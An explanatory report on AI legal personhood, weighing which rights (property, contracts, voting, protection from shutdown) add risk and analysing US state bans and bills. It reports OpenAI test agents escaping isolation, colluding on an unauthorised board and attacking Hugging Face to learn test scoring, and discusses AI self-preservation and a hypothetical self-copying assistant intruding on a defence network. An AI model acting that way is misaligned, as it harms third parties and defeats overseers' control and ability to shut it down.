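# Narrow legal statuses for AI and targeted bans on voting, banking and trading

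## What legal personhood is and what the law gives AI today

Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity hold rights and bear duties in its own name. All human beings, companies, charities and governments have it, and a few legal systems have extended some form of it to temples, a river or an ecosystem. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not have it. Scholars have debated whether some of them should since the 1980s, and legislators took up the question around 2017, when the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four American states that have since ruled it out by statute. The debate is now mostly about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human direction. An agent can negotiate a purchase or place a trade without anyone approving that step, and if it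 causes a loss, the injured party may struggle to find a person who was at fault.

A right is a claim that its holder can enforce against others, in court if necessary, such as a seller's claim to be paid or a landowner's claim to keep strangers off the land. A duty is something the law requires of its holder, who may be penalised or have to pay damages for breaching it. Lawyers divide the entities that can have both rights and duties into natural persons and juristic persons. A natural person is a human being, whose basic rights the law recognises rather than grants for convenience. A juristic person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person for practical purposes. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the reasons for recognising natural persons "inherent" and those for creating juristic persons "instrumental". Arguments about AI can be sorted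 the same way. The concern that an AI might suffer is an inherent reason, while the concern that accident victims will have nobody to sue is an instrumental one that applies even if no AI can feel anything.

### A company, a child and a ship

The Dutch East India Company is the usual early example of a juristic person. From 1602, it could own property, make contracts and go to court as one entity rather than as a group of individual merchants (Brakel 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). A modern company works the same way. Directors and staff act for the company, but the contracts and debts belong to the company itself. Its owners normally lose no more than they put in, a rule called limited liability, though courts can set that rule aside where the owners have used the company to commit fraud. A company cannot marry or vote.

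A child is a natural person from birth. Nobody may own her and the law protects her from harm, yet she cannot make most contracts or start a lawsuit without a guardian. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) uses the example of an adolescent with her own savings to distinguish having separate legal affairs from being independent, which people often confuse. Her father's creditors cannot reach her money, so her legal affairs are separate from his, but he still has some control over how she spends it, so she is not independent. A legislature could treat an AI agent the same way by setting up a fund for it that the developer's creditors cannot reach and requiring a human to approve every payment from the fund.

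Ships are an odd case because maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). A court arrests the ship, and if the owners do not come forward to satisfy the claim, it can sell the ship or the cargo to pay the judgment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rule to the difficulty of reaching shipowners, who may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, while the ship is in the harbour. It is doubtful that this makes the ship a legal person. The procedure may only be a way to get money for a claimant who cannot reach the owner. Although the ship can be sued, it has no rights of its own, so the owner is the one who sues when another vessel rams it.

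### One status or a bundle

Examples like these led Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, to treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties. For him, asking whether an entity should be a legal person means asking which rights and duties it can and should have, and the answer varies with the entity. He considered two imagined cases. In one, a program already invests a trust's money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, and the person setting up the next trust decides to do without a human trustee. In the other, an AI claims individual rights under the United States Constitution. The first case depends on whether the program is competent and who would cover the loss if it made a mistake, while the second depends on consciousness and intention. An AI might therefore qualify as a trustee but not for constitutional rights, which makes sense only if an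 entity can have some of the rights and duties of a legal person without having them all.

In his Bundle Theory, Kurki lists the parts of legal personhood, which include owning property, making contracts, answering for wrongs, having basic protections and not being anybody's property. He counts an entity as a person when it has enough of them. Leibo and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, put more weight on how freely a society can rearrange the parts. They draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities split ownership into separate rights, so that a farmer might have the right to use a field but not to sell it. They see no reason an AI could not have "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that it could be penalized for wrongs but could not vote.

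Two different views oppose this one. The first, the all-or-nothing view, holds that personhood rests on some essence, such as consciousness or rationality. An entity with the essence gets the full set of human rights and responsibilities, and an entity without it remains a thing. This summary comes from Leibo and colleagues, who reject the view, but the view does have some appeal. Nobody thinks a human being can be only partly a person, and partial status has an ugly history. The law gave enslaved people and married women only some of a person's legal standing and called this natural. A defender can also answer the example of the child by saying that she is wholly a person who can't yet use her rights, so a guardian uses them for her. The company is harder to explain, because its bundle of rights contains no vote for a guardian to cast, yet lawyers still call it a person.

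On the other opposing view, which Novelli, Floridi and Sartor call "singularist" in *AI as Legal Persons*, an entity that holds, or can hold, a single right or duty is already a legal person. Kurki argues against a similar view, which he calls the Orthodox View. He imagines a legislature that comes to think household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. The robots would then arguably have a right. But animals have similar rights, and slaves had them, and the law classed both as non-persons.

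The disagreement matters when drafting statutes. Suppose a legislature bars AI from "legal personhood" without defining the term, and a later law requires AI agents themselves to keep records of their transactions. Under the singularist view, the record-keeping duty makes the agent a person, so the two laws conflict. Kurki's view avoids the conflict because a single duty falls far short of personhood. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to lean towards the bundle approach (they call it "cluster"), in line with earlier personhood cases. The bundle view better describes how the law already treats companies and children. A careful drafter would still define "legal personhood", or avoid the term and name the specific rights at issue.

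### Five statuses

If personhood divides, a law on AI has many possible settings. Five of them cover most of what legislators and scholars have proposed.

| Status | Can others sue the AI? | Can it own property? | Can it make contracts? | Can it sue? | Can it vote? | Can it claim constitutional protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No; they sue its maker, owner or user | No | No; its deals bind the user | No | No | No |
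| Bearer of duties only | Not for money; a court could order its shutdown or alteration | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liability-only status | Yes, up to the value of its fund | Only the money set aside for claims | Only to insure that fund, if at all | No; it can only defend claims | No | No |
| Company-type status with private-law rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps in part |
| Full citizenship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

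The law treats an AI system as an object that can be owned, however capable it is. Kurki's example is an investment bank's trading software, which buys and sells faster than any human could follow. It trades in the bank's name and with the bank's funds, and the bank must honour whatever contracts the software enters. If the outcome is bad enough, the bank may be able to sue the designer, but not the software.

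A bearer of duties only has legal obligations but no rights. The precedent is slavery in the American South, where courts held slaves criminally responsible while other people owned them. Kurki calls this kind of personhood "purely onerous". An AI with this status could not pay fines, because it would own nothing, but a court could have it disabled. Kurki points out that this threat could work even if the AI had no fear or self-interest, because a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid whatever would stop it from reaching that goal. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes a related proposal, "law-following AI", under which sufficiently capable agents would owe legal duties whether or not anyone called them persons. Under any of these arrangements, a human or a company would still have to compensate the victim.

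Liability-only status also lets a court make the AI, or a fund tied to it, pay for harm, and gives the AI only the rights that this requires. The closest parallel in existing law is the arrested ship. The European Parliament's 2017 text started from the same idea, with "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", but the same sentence went on to suggest electronic personality for robots that deal independently with third parties. A reader could miss this step, which already comes close to the status of a company. Chesterman objects to the whole idea because a self-driving car that is its own legal person will pay nothing if it owns nothing, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. The objection is sound against a bare declaration that the AI is liable, which is why the definition of this status mentions a fund.

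Company-type status gives an AI the private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Brakel calls this the "thin" version of personhood and says that it includes neither the vote nor free speech. He is right about the vote, but Solum notes that American companies hold constitutional rights to freedom of speech, due process and equal protection, which is why the table has a "perhaps". A legislature that models an AI's status on company law can easily leave out the vote, but it does not have final authority over constitutional rights, and an AI with company-type status might claim the ones that companies have.

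Full citizenship, which Brakel calls "thick", is the status of an adult citizen and includes the political rights to vote and stand for office. Laws against cruelty, like Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act, fall outside this scale. They could protect an AI that the law otherwise treats as an object, much as they protect a dog.

### The position in late 2026

The law today treats AI systems as objects. According to AI Frontiers, American law does not recognise them as persons with rights and duties of their own. Novelli and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act and its reformed product liability rules both treat AI as a product. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, and similar statutes elsewhere uphold contracts made by software, but they bind the person using the software, which Chesterman compares to the way a slip of the pen commits the writer.

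US law is less clear about whether an AI system is a product, a service or a platform, and the choice affects what a victim has to prove. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that some states are confused over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and that "the liability rules are really different". Only humans and companies can be held responsible for an AI system, but how often they will be is still in dispute. Brakel offers a common reassurance, that under the present rules AI systems are tools and the companies creating them are "on the hook". A month later his own campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, published *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of a model bill, which complains that developers deny that state product liability laws apply to them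 and that courts are unsure.

Under the existing approach, courts look for a principal, the human or company on whose behalf an agent acts, and let the victim recover from that principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies two situations in which this search fails: somebody has set the agent up to act on its own behalf, or the agent has outlived its principal or become detached from one. The paper proposes a technical solution, a registry that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost its owner would lose its credentials and with them its access to other systems. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead recognise such an agent as a person.

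Judges have had few chances to rule on the legal status of AI, and have not needed to. Stephen Thaler tried to register artwork in the United States with an AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and he lost his appeal. According to *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, the case was decided on the meaning of "author" in the statute and did not address the legal status of AI. Courts also seem unlikely to grant AI a legal status on their own initiative. Novelli and colleagues cite Nadia Banteka's study of American decisions on artificial entities, in which courts relied most often on a basis in statute, at 45 per cent. The ability to sue and be sued came next at 15 per cent, but that condition is circular because personhood confers that ability.

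The apparent exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Novelli and colleagues regard this as the only formal grant of personhood to an AI so far, but a largely symbolic one, a performance that promoted the market for social robots and had no concrete consequences for the enforcement of rights. Chesterman calls it a publicity stunt, along with the online "residency" that Tokyo gave in the same year to a chatbot presented as a seven-year-old boy. The episode gives legislatures no working precedent, because it offers no enforceable answer on what Sophia may own, who pays if it injures someone, or how it would bring a claim.

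Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI some form of personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Pressure on that position is growing. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common, and ask what happens when an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers causes damage years after its owner's death. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina would let AI run companies. But public opinion leans heavily the other way. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, cited by Brakel, 77 per cent wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The AI developer Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) contrasts that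 phrase with the certainty of the state bans.

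## Working out the risk that each right adds

A legislature that can grant the parts of legal personhood separately needs a way to tell which parts are dangerous. AI Frontiers points out that the danger depends on the rights granted, and that a status that only imposes liability is far from citizenship, but it does not rank the rights in between. The legislature needs to estimate the risk that each right adds, meaning the harm the right makes possible or more likely, beyond what an AI could do without it. A bank account in an AI's own name adds little risk of theft if the AI can already steal through somebody else's account, though having its own account may make the money harder to recover.

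### Harm that needs no legal status

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

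None of these agents owned anything or could have gone to court. The attack required computing power, network access and a weakness in another company's security. OpenAI, a legal person, was already supplying the computing power. A law denying AI personhood would have made no difference. The same is true of most harms that are already illegal, because an AI can break into a computer without having any legal rights. Voting is different because a ballot counts only if the law recognises the person casting it as a voter. An AI with no legal status might sway an election or commit electoral fraud, but it cannot vote.

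In CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, asks how much more dangerous agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be if they assumed that "their welfare and rights were under attack". That worry concerns what developers train a model to believe about itself, which is separate from what the law grants it. A model could hold that belief even in Idaho, which has banned AI personhood. Laws may influence training, since models learn from what people write about those laws, but the attack doesn't show how much.

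### Five questions to ask of a right

Before granting an AI any right, a drafter can ask:

1. What harm does the right enable?
2. Could an AI do that harm without it?
3. Does the harm grow when somebody copies the AI?
4. Can the state take the right back?
5. Would a narrower rule serve the same purpose?

A right that is harmless when one AI holds it may be dangerous when a million copies hold it, a problem that hardly arises for humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

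Whether a state can revoke a right depends partly on why it granted that right. Alexander and Simon (2026) stress in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state may dissolve a company but cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. A statute that makes an AI a juristic person is therefore easier to repeal than one that recognises it as a natural person.

Nobody has measured the risks in the table below, so its entries are based on how each right works. Being sued is a burden, but the table includes it because a claim against the AI can let the humans behind it avoid liability.

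| Right | Harm it enables | Possible without it? | Does copying multiply it? | Can the state undo it? | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being sued | The owner escapes the bill by pointing to the AI | Partly; owners already use shell companies | Yes, if each copy has its own small fund | Yes | Let victims claim against the owner as well |
| Owning property | An AI builds up wealth that no human controls | Partly, through a human front or stolen accounts | Yes, though copies may compete for the same work | With difficulty once it holds assets | Allow only a fund reserved for claims |
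| Contracting | An AI hires people and computing power without a human's consent | Largely; software already makes contracts that bind its user | Yes | Yes, for future contracts | Allow contracts only in a human's or company's name |
| Suing | An AI floods the courts or forces a supplier to keep serving it | Partly; it can draft claims for a human to file | Yes | Yes | Allow it only to defend claims |
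| Managing a company | An AI controls staff and money behind a company's name | Partly; directors can follow its advice | Somewhat; one AI could already run many companies | Yes, by removing it | Require a human to approve major decisions |
| Political spending | An AI buys influence over lawmakers | Largely, if its owner agrees to pay | Yes, where limits apply to each donor | Yes, unless the lawmakers depend on the money | Treat all such spending as the owner's |
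| Voting | AI voters outnumber humans | No, short of fraud | Yes, without a natural limit | Hardly; AI voters would have a say in the repeal | Let AI advise voters |
| Holding office | An AI exercises public power | Partly; officials can follow its advice | Little, because the number of posts is fixed | Yes, if humans can remove it | Let AI advise officials |
| Protection against being switched off | A dangerous system keeps running during a legal dispute | Partly; it might resist or copy itself elsewhere | Yes, if every copy can demand a hearing | Hardly, if the law treats the AI as a natural person | Allow immediate suspension and review it afterwards |

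Voting adds the most risk, because the harm couldn't happen without the right, grows with every copy of the AI, and is hard to reverse. Contracting adds less risk than it might seem to, because it mainly changes whose money backs the promise. Property rights mainly remove a human veto. An AI without them can already recommend a purchase, but its owner can refuse to pay.

Granting a right can also reduce risk. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that AI systems with human-level abilities will by default pursue goals that humans do not share, and that the resulting competition could turn violent. They would give such systems economic rights so that both sides gain more from many small trades over time than from a fight, much as commerce discourages war between countries. Their case rests on human safety, not AI welfare. It would support property and contract rights,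 but only while an AI needs something that humans can sell it, because an AI that could take what it wanted would have less reason to trade. The argument also concerns future systems. AI Frontiers, which opposes the state bans, thinks that today's language models probably should not receive legal personhood.

### How rights combine

Assessing rights one at a time can miss the harm they do together. Suppose an AI may own property and make contracts but may not vote or give money to candidates. It keeps what it earns and hires a lobbying firm to oppose a bill on data centres. It then pays for polling in the districts of undecided legislators and buys advertisements there. The AI has used its property and contract rights to buy political influence without breaking either ban. If it could not own property, its owner would have had to pay, and reporters could have looked for the person behind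 the spending.

A ban on AI political donations would not affect any of this unless it also covered payments for political services. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that freedom of speech would need to be adjusted for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance law may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations.

Property can also protect an AI from being switched off, even under a statute that doesn't itself do so. The United States Constitution requires due process before the government takes property, so an AI that owned its servers could contest their seizure. If it rented them and had the right to sue, it could ask a court to hold the hosting company to the lease. To grant private-law rights without this effect, a drafter could bar an AI from owning the hardware it runs on and let any supplier of computing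 power end the contract on safety grounds.

Granting weaker versions of a right does not solve the problem. If each copy of an AI system has a tenth of a vote, ten copies have a whole vote. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers giving partial rights to AI systems whose personhood is in dispute. He warns that large numbers of them could still sway elections and build up wealth, and that their interests could outweigh those of a smaller number of humans.

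### Which AI is the person?

A legislature has to know how many AIs there are before it can give each one a right. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, and they work with models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then, some of the systems no longer exist. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or 18, because each had its own task and memory.

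Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with stable goals, distinct from other AIs. Thin identification is enough for a law that holds only humans liable, but a law that gives rights to AIs also needs thick identification, because a right must have a holder.

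Suppose a freight broker runs 10,000 agents for 40 large customers. Each agent is a running copy of the same model, which the broker rents from a developer. Each customer has its own deployment, a group of agents that share records and instructions. Suppose also that the law gives AI persons the right to make political donations of up to $1,000 each.

| Who is the person? | AI persons working for the broker | Most they can donate | Main difficulty |
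|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | $1,000 | The same person also works for every other firm that rents the model |
| The deployment | 40 | $40,000 | The broker can split one deployment into several |
| The running copy | 10,000 | $10 million | The broker can add copies, and a copy may be gone before anyone sues it |

Counting each model as one holder of rights keeps the number of holders down but makes sanctions hard to target. If a court suspended the model because of one broker's agent, firms with no connection to the case would lose it too. Counting each copy makes sanctions easier to target, provided the copy still exists, but lets anyone with enough hardware create new holders of rights. Shulman and Bostrom show that as digital minds multiplied, a basic income paid equally to every person would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower running cost of a digital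 mind. They suggest that the law might restrict copying, or make whoever creates duplicates share a single vote with them. The same sharing rule would work for the broker's donations, with one $1,000 limit for all 10,000 copies.

Philosophy does not settle how to count AI copies. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, just as the law holds a person responsible for what she did years ago. Leibo and colleagues prefer to focus on the persistent agent, which keeps its memory and adapts over time, rather than the underlying model. This is closest to counting deployments, and the agent is likely to exist when a case reaches court, but the approach still needs a rule against splitting one agent into several.

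Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" so that the law can avoid counting AIs directly. Humans own the corporation and AIs run it, but it can act only through a secure digital certificate, so every authorised action can be traced to a human owner. They also expect the AIs in charge to admit only other AIs that share their goals, because a corporation that chooses badly could eventually run out of money and computing power. The register of owners could work under a liability-only status, but sorting AIs by their goals requires the corporation to have property of its own to lose. A legislature would therefore be granting property rights, which are among the riskier rights, in order to find out who holds them, relying on an untested economic prediction.

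### The dispute over the off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warned in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would mean people were not allowed to shut them down, and that some models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments. Alexander and Simon list Suleyman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark as sharing this fear. Harari and Tegmark appeared together at Davos in January 2026. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that rights and personhood would make AI much harder to contain and to align with human aims.

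In *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported that Suleyman sees no evidence that current systems are conscious but says he would change his mind if some appeared. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop development until they could design it out. Alexander and Simon do not advocate building conscious systems either, but they ask what the law should do if somebody builds one.

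Alexander and Simon first set aside company-type status, which they say gives an AI no fundamental right to exist. That is correct, but dissolving the company does not stop the software, and the company may have property rights in the servers. The hard case is an AI that the law recognises as a natural person, which they assume would have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human's right to life. They distinguish suspending an AI from deleting it. Suspension saves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, so that it can later resume where it stopped. They argue that this restricts the AI's liberty but does not end its existence. The law already restricts human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and commitment to psychiatric hospitals.

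Under the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistaken decision, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. For a suspended AI, the private interest is fairly small, since it experiences nothing and can resume later. The government's interest in preventing deaths is large. Deletion changes the balance because nobody can reverse a mistaken deletion. Alexander and Simon also draw on the human rights principle that a restriction should be the mildest one that works, which counts against deletion whenever suspension is enough.

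In their scheme, a monitoring AI without rights could suspend a dangerous system immediately. They suggest using "Scientist AI" for this, Bengio's own proposal for a safer kind of system. After a suspension, a board of humans and AI persons would review the case, with a representative speaking for the suspended AI. Reviews would recur at set intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion.

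Judging by the Hugging Face attack, Alexander and Simon have a good answer to Bengio on emergencies. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A rule allowing suspension before a hearing would not have slowed OpenAI down, because the delay came from working out what had happened.

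Alexander and Simon's answer is weaker once the emergency is over. They cite *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. If courts applied that standard to AI, the government might struggle to keep a system suspended when experts suspected hidden aims but could not prove them. Alexander and Simon would limit natural personhood to systems with a robust inclination to behave morally, so a system that nobody could align would probably not have this protection, but one that had fooled its assessors would.

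Developers routinely stop, test, retrain and replace models, so most shutdowns are not emergencies. Schwitzgebel warns that even partial legal protection would hamper testing, confinement and involuntary modification as well as shut-off. Alexander and Simon focus on what governments may do and leave out human rights claims between private parties. They cite Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists as proof that storage is affordable. But their test requires preserving the state of every running agent, which would be a much larger task.

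They also claim that rights could make shutdown easier. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model, an AI's willingness to be switched off depends on what it expects to lose, so a credible promise to restore it should make resistance less attractive. By contrast, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI adds basic protections, such as a right not to be turned off, to a formal model of conflict between humans and AI, and finds that these alone cannot reliably keep humans safe. The two results may be compatible, since a promise of restoration is milder than a right to stay on. Both depend on the AI believing that humans will keep their word.

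Alexander and Simon accept that their system would make permanent deletion legally difficult and would leave some risk that a restored AI would reoffend. Bengio's fear is therefore justified for natural personhood wherever safety requires deletion, for instance if thieves could steal the stored weights and restart the AI. But a liability-only status need not give the AI any interest in continuing to run, so this fear is not a reason to reject it. A drafter can remove doubt by stating that the status creates no right to continued operation.

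### A firm with 10,000 agents

Suppose that one of the freight broker's agents breaks into a port's booking system to get earlier slots, and the port loses $2 million.

If the law treats the agents as objects, the port sues the broker, which can switch off all 10,000 the same afternoon. How the law counts them makes no difference, and the added risk is zero by definition. The port may go unpaid if the broker is insolvent, but it runs that risk with any broker.

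If the agents bear duties only, a court can also order the guilty agent altered or disabled. The court first has to identify the agent, which may already have finished its task and disappeared. An order against the whole model would interrupt businesses that had nothing to do with the port. The broker might also try to blame the agent, so the statute should state that the owner remains liable.

Suppose that, under a liability-only status, the law requires the broker to set aside $5 million. If the money is split equally among the agents, each has a $500 fund, and a port that can prove its case against only one agent collects $500. A single fund for the whole fleet would pay the port's $2 million claim in full.

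With company-type status, the number of companies matters even more. If one company holds the whole fleet, there is one owner to trace and one donation limit, and the state can dissolve the company. If every agent becomes its own company, the 10,000 companies can trade with one another and move money out of the one the port is suing. They can donate $10 million in total, and each can rent servers in its own name and go to court to keep them.

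If every copy has full citizenship, the agents have 10,000 votes, and anyone who can pay for more hardware can create more voters. The broker can no longer own its agents. If the authorities suspended all of them after the break-in, and each review took an hour, one full-time reviewer would need about five years to hear every case once. A legislature that wanted to repeal their citizenship would have to answer to the agents as voters.

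## Reading the blanket bans that states have passed

A blanket ban denies AI every form of legal personhood, so a legislature that passes one does not have to decide separately whether AI may vote or hold a bank account. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed short laws that people usually describe as blanket bans, but the laws do not all forbid the same thing. They differ in their operative words, the words that produce the legal effect.

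### How the four laws deny personhood

Idaho's law, the first of the four, provides that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Representative Tammy Nichols first proposed to deny personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include companies. Within a week she brought the committee a new bill that added the word "nonhuman" and a saving clause, which protects existing legal positions from a new law. The clause covers any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised as a legal person before 1 July 2022. The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022. AI Frontiers incorrectly dates the signing to late in the year.

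Idaho's text does not define personhood, so a later law that placed even one duty on AI agents could start a dispute over whether it broke the ban. The text also does not identify who is barred from granting personhood.

Utah's law of 2024 fills both gaps. Under it, a "governmental entity" may not grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include the courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. Legal personhood means "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other person, so the ban covers the kind of status companies have as well as that of human beings. It is unclear whether having a single obligation would amount to personhood. At a Senate hearing on the bill, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great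 Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that equates personhood with rights and obligations. A liability-only status for AI would raise the same problem.

Tennessee's 2026 law is a single sentence, under which a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or any type of machine. It contains no prohibition. The bill as first filed also defined "life" and "natural person", but LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced the whole text on 6 April. The law removes duties along with rights, so where the code forbids "a person" to do something, the rule binds whoever runs the AI but not the AI itself. The law does not prevent the legislature from setting up a compensation fund for AI accidents, as long as it doesn't rely on the word "person" to do so.

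North Dakota reached a similar result in 2023. The original bill would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to AI, animals, the environment, corporations and governmental entities. Taken literally, it would have left the state's companies unable to own anything. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the code, and Liebman concludes that the law as passed does not prohibit granting personhood as such.

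None of the four bans can bind a later legislature, because one ordinary statute can repeal or override another. Utah's ban therefore does little to constrain the legislature, even though it names it. The ban matters more for courts, agencies and local governments, which cannot repeal it. If the Idaho or Utah legislature wanted to create a liability-only status, it should state in the new law that the law applies despite the ban, because both states' bans open with a clause giving them priority over other provisions of law.

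### What the longer bills add

Some later bills not only deny AI personhood but also declare that it is not sentient (able to feel), bar it from holding certain roles and property, and make humans liable for the harm it causes.

| Law or bill | Denies personhood | Declares AI non-sentient | Lists forbidden roles and holdings | Makes humans liable | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Yes | No | No | No | In force since July 2022 |
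| North Dakota, HB 1361 | Only by defining "person" | No | No | No | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah, HB 249 | Yes | No | No | No | Signed March 2024 |
| Tennessee, HB 849 / SB 837 | Only by defining "person" | No | No | No | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio, HB 469 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three hearings, no recorded vote |
| Missouri, HB 1746 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Died in 2026 |
| Missouri, HB 2286 | Yes | No | No | No | Not enacted |
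| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Yes | No | No | No | Passed the House; not enacted |
| Wisconsin, AB 959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bars AI from bearing responsibility | Hearing in February 2026; not enacted |

Every law that has passed does only the first of these things. Sponsors often promise to hold humans accountable, and critics often object to legislatures ruling on consciousness, but the enacted laws cover neither subject.

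The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is the most comprehensive of the longer bills. It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. AI systems could not be legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts. This clause would deny AI legal title but would still let it manage assets day to day. The word "controlling" does not outlaw trading software, because the next sentence gives any assets that an AI has generated or managed to the person responsible for it, which implies that AI will go on managing assets.

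The bill is less clear about who gets the assets. It gives them to the person responsible for the AI's "development, deployment, or operation", but a different person may be responsible for each. A developer might build a model, a freight broker deploy it, and the broker's customer operate it. If the agent earned a commission, all three could claim it, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them.

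The liability section has a similar flaw. It makes the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, while a developer may be liable if a defect in the system caused it. But the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer could also be an owner. Strohacker (2025), a legislative attorney, also found in the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

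Missouri's HB 1746 is very similar. The Missouri House of Representatives' summary, *HB 1746*, lists the same barred roles, the same limits on property and financial accounts, and largely the same liability rules. A committee later revised the definitions, replacing "owner" and "manufacturer" with "deployer" and "end-user", according to the House's summary of the revised bill, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*.

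The twins differ on parent companies. Both list three situations in which a victim could reach the parent behind an AI subsidiary:

- somebody deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages
- somebody used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability
- the parent controlled decisions about the AI while sheltering behind layers of companies

In Missouri's version, a court may hold the parent accountable in any of these three situations. Ohio's version relieves the parent of liability for violations of the bill unless the claimant proves one of the three. Under Ohio's version, a victim who could have held the parent liable on some other ground might no longer be able to, which is odd for a bill whose purpose is accountability.

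Wisconsin's AB 959 also has the structure of the longer bills. It would have amended the state's general definition of "person" and added a new section on AI, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026). The local radio station MIX 108 reported that the new rules would keep AI out of company leadership and stop it from owning or controlling financial accounts. Missouri's HB 2286 and Oklahoma's HB 3546 are much shorter. The Missouri bill repeats Utah's list, according to the summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*. The Oklahoma bill resembles Idaho's law and, according to BillTrack50, also has a saving clause for companies and other bodies that the law already recognises.

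### Where the bills stand, and why counts differ

Tennessee's bill passed 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, and became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick dates the law to 23 April. None of the other bills has become law.

Oklahoma came closest, when its House passed HB 3546 by 94 to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, when the bill was listed for floor debate. After the session, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had enacted little on AI apart from a law on its use in schools. The sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said he would look at reviving some of his ideas, though he can run only eight bills a year.

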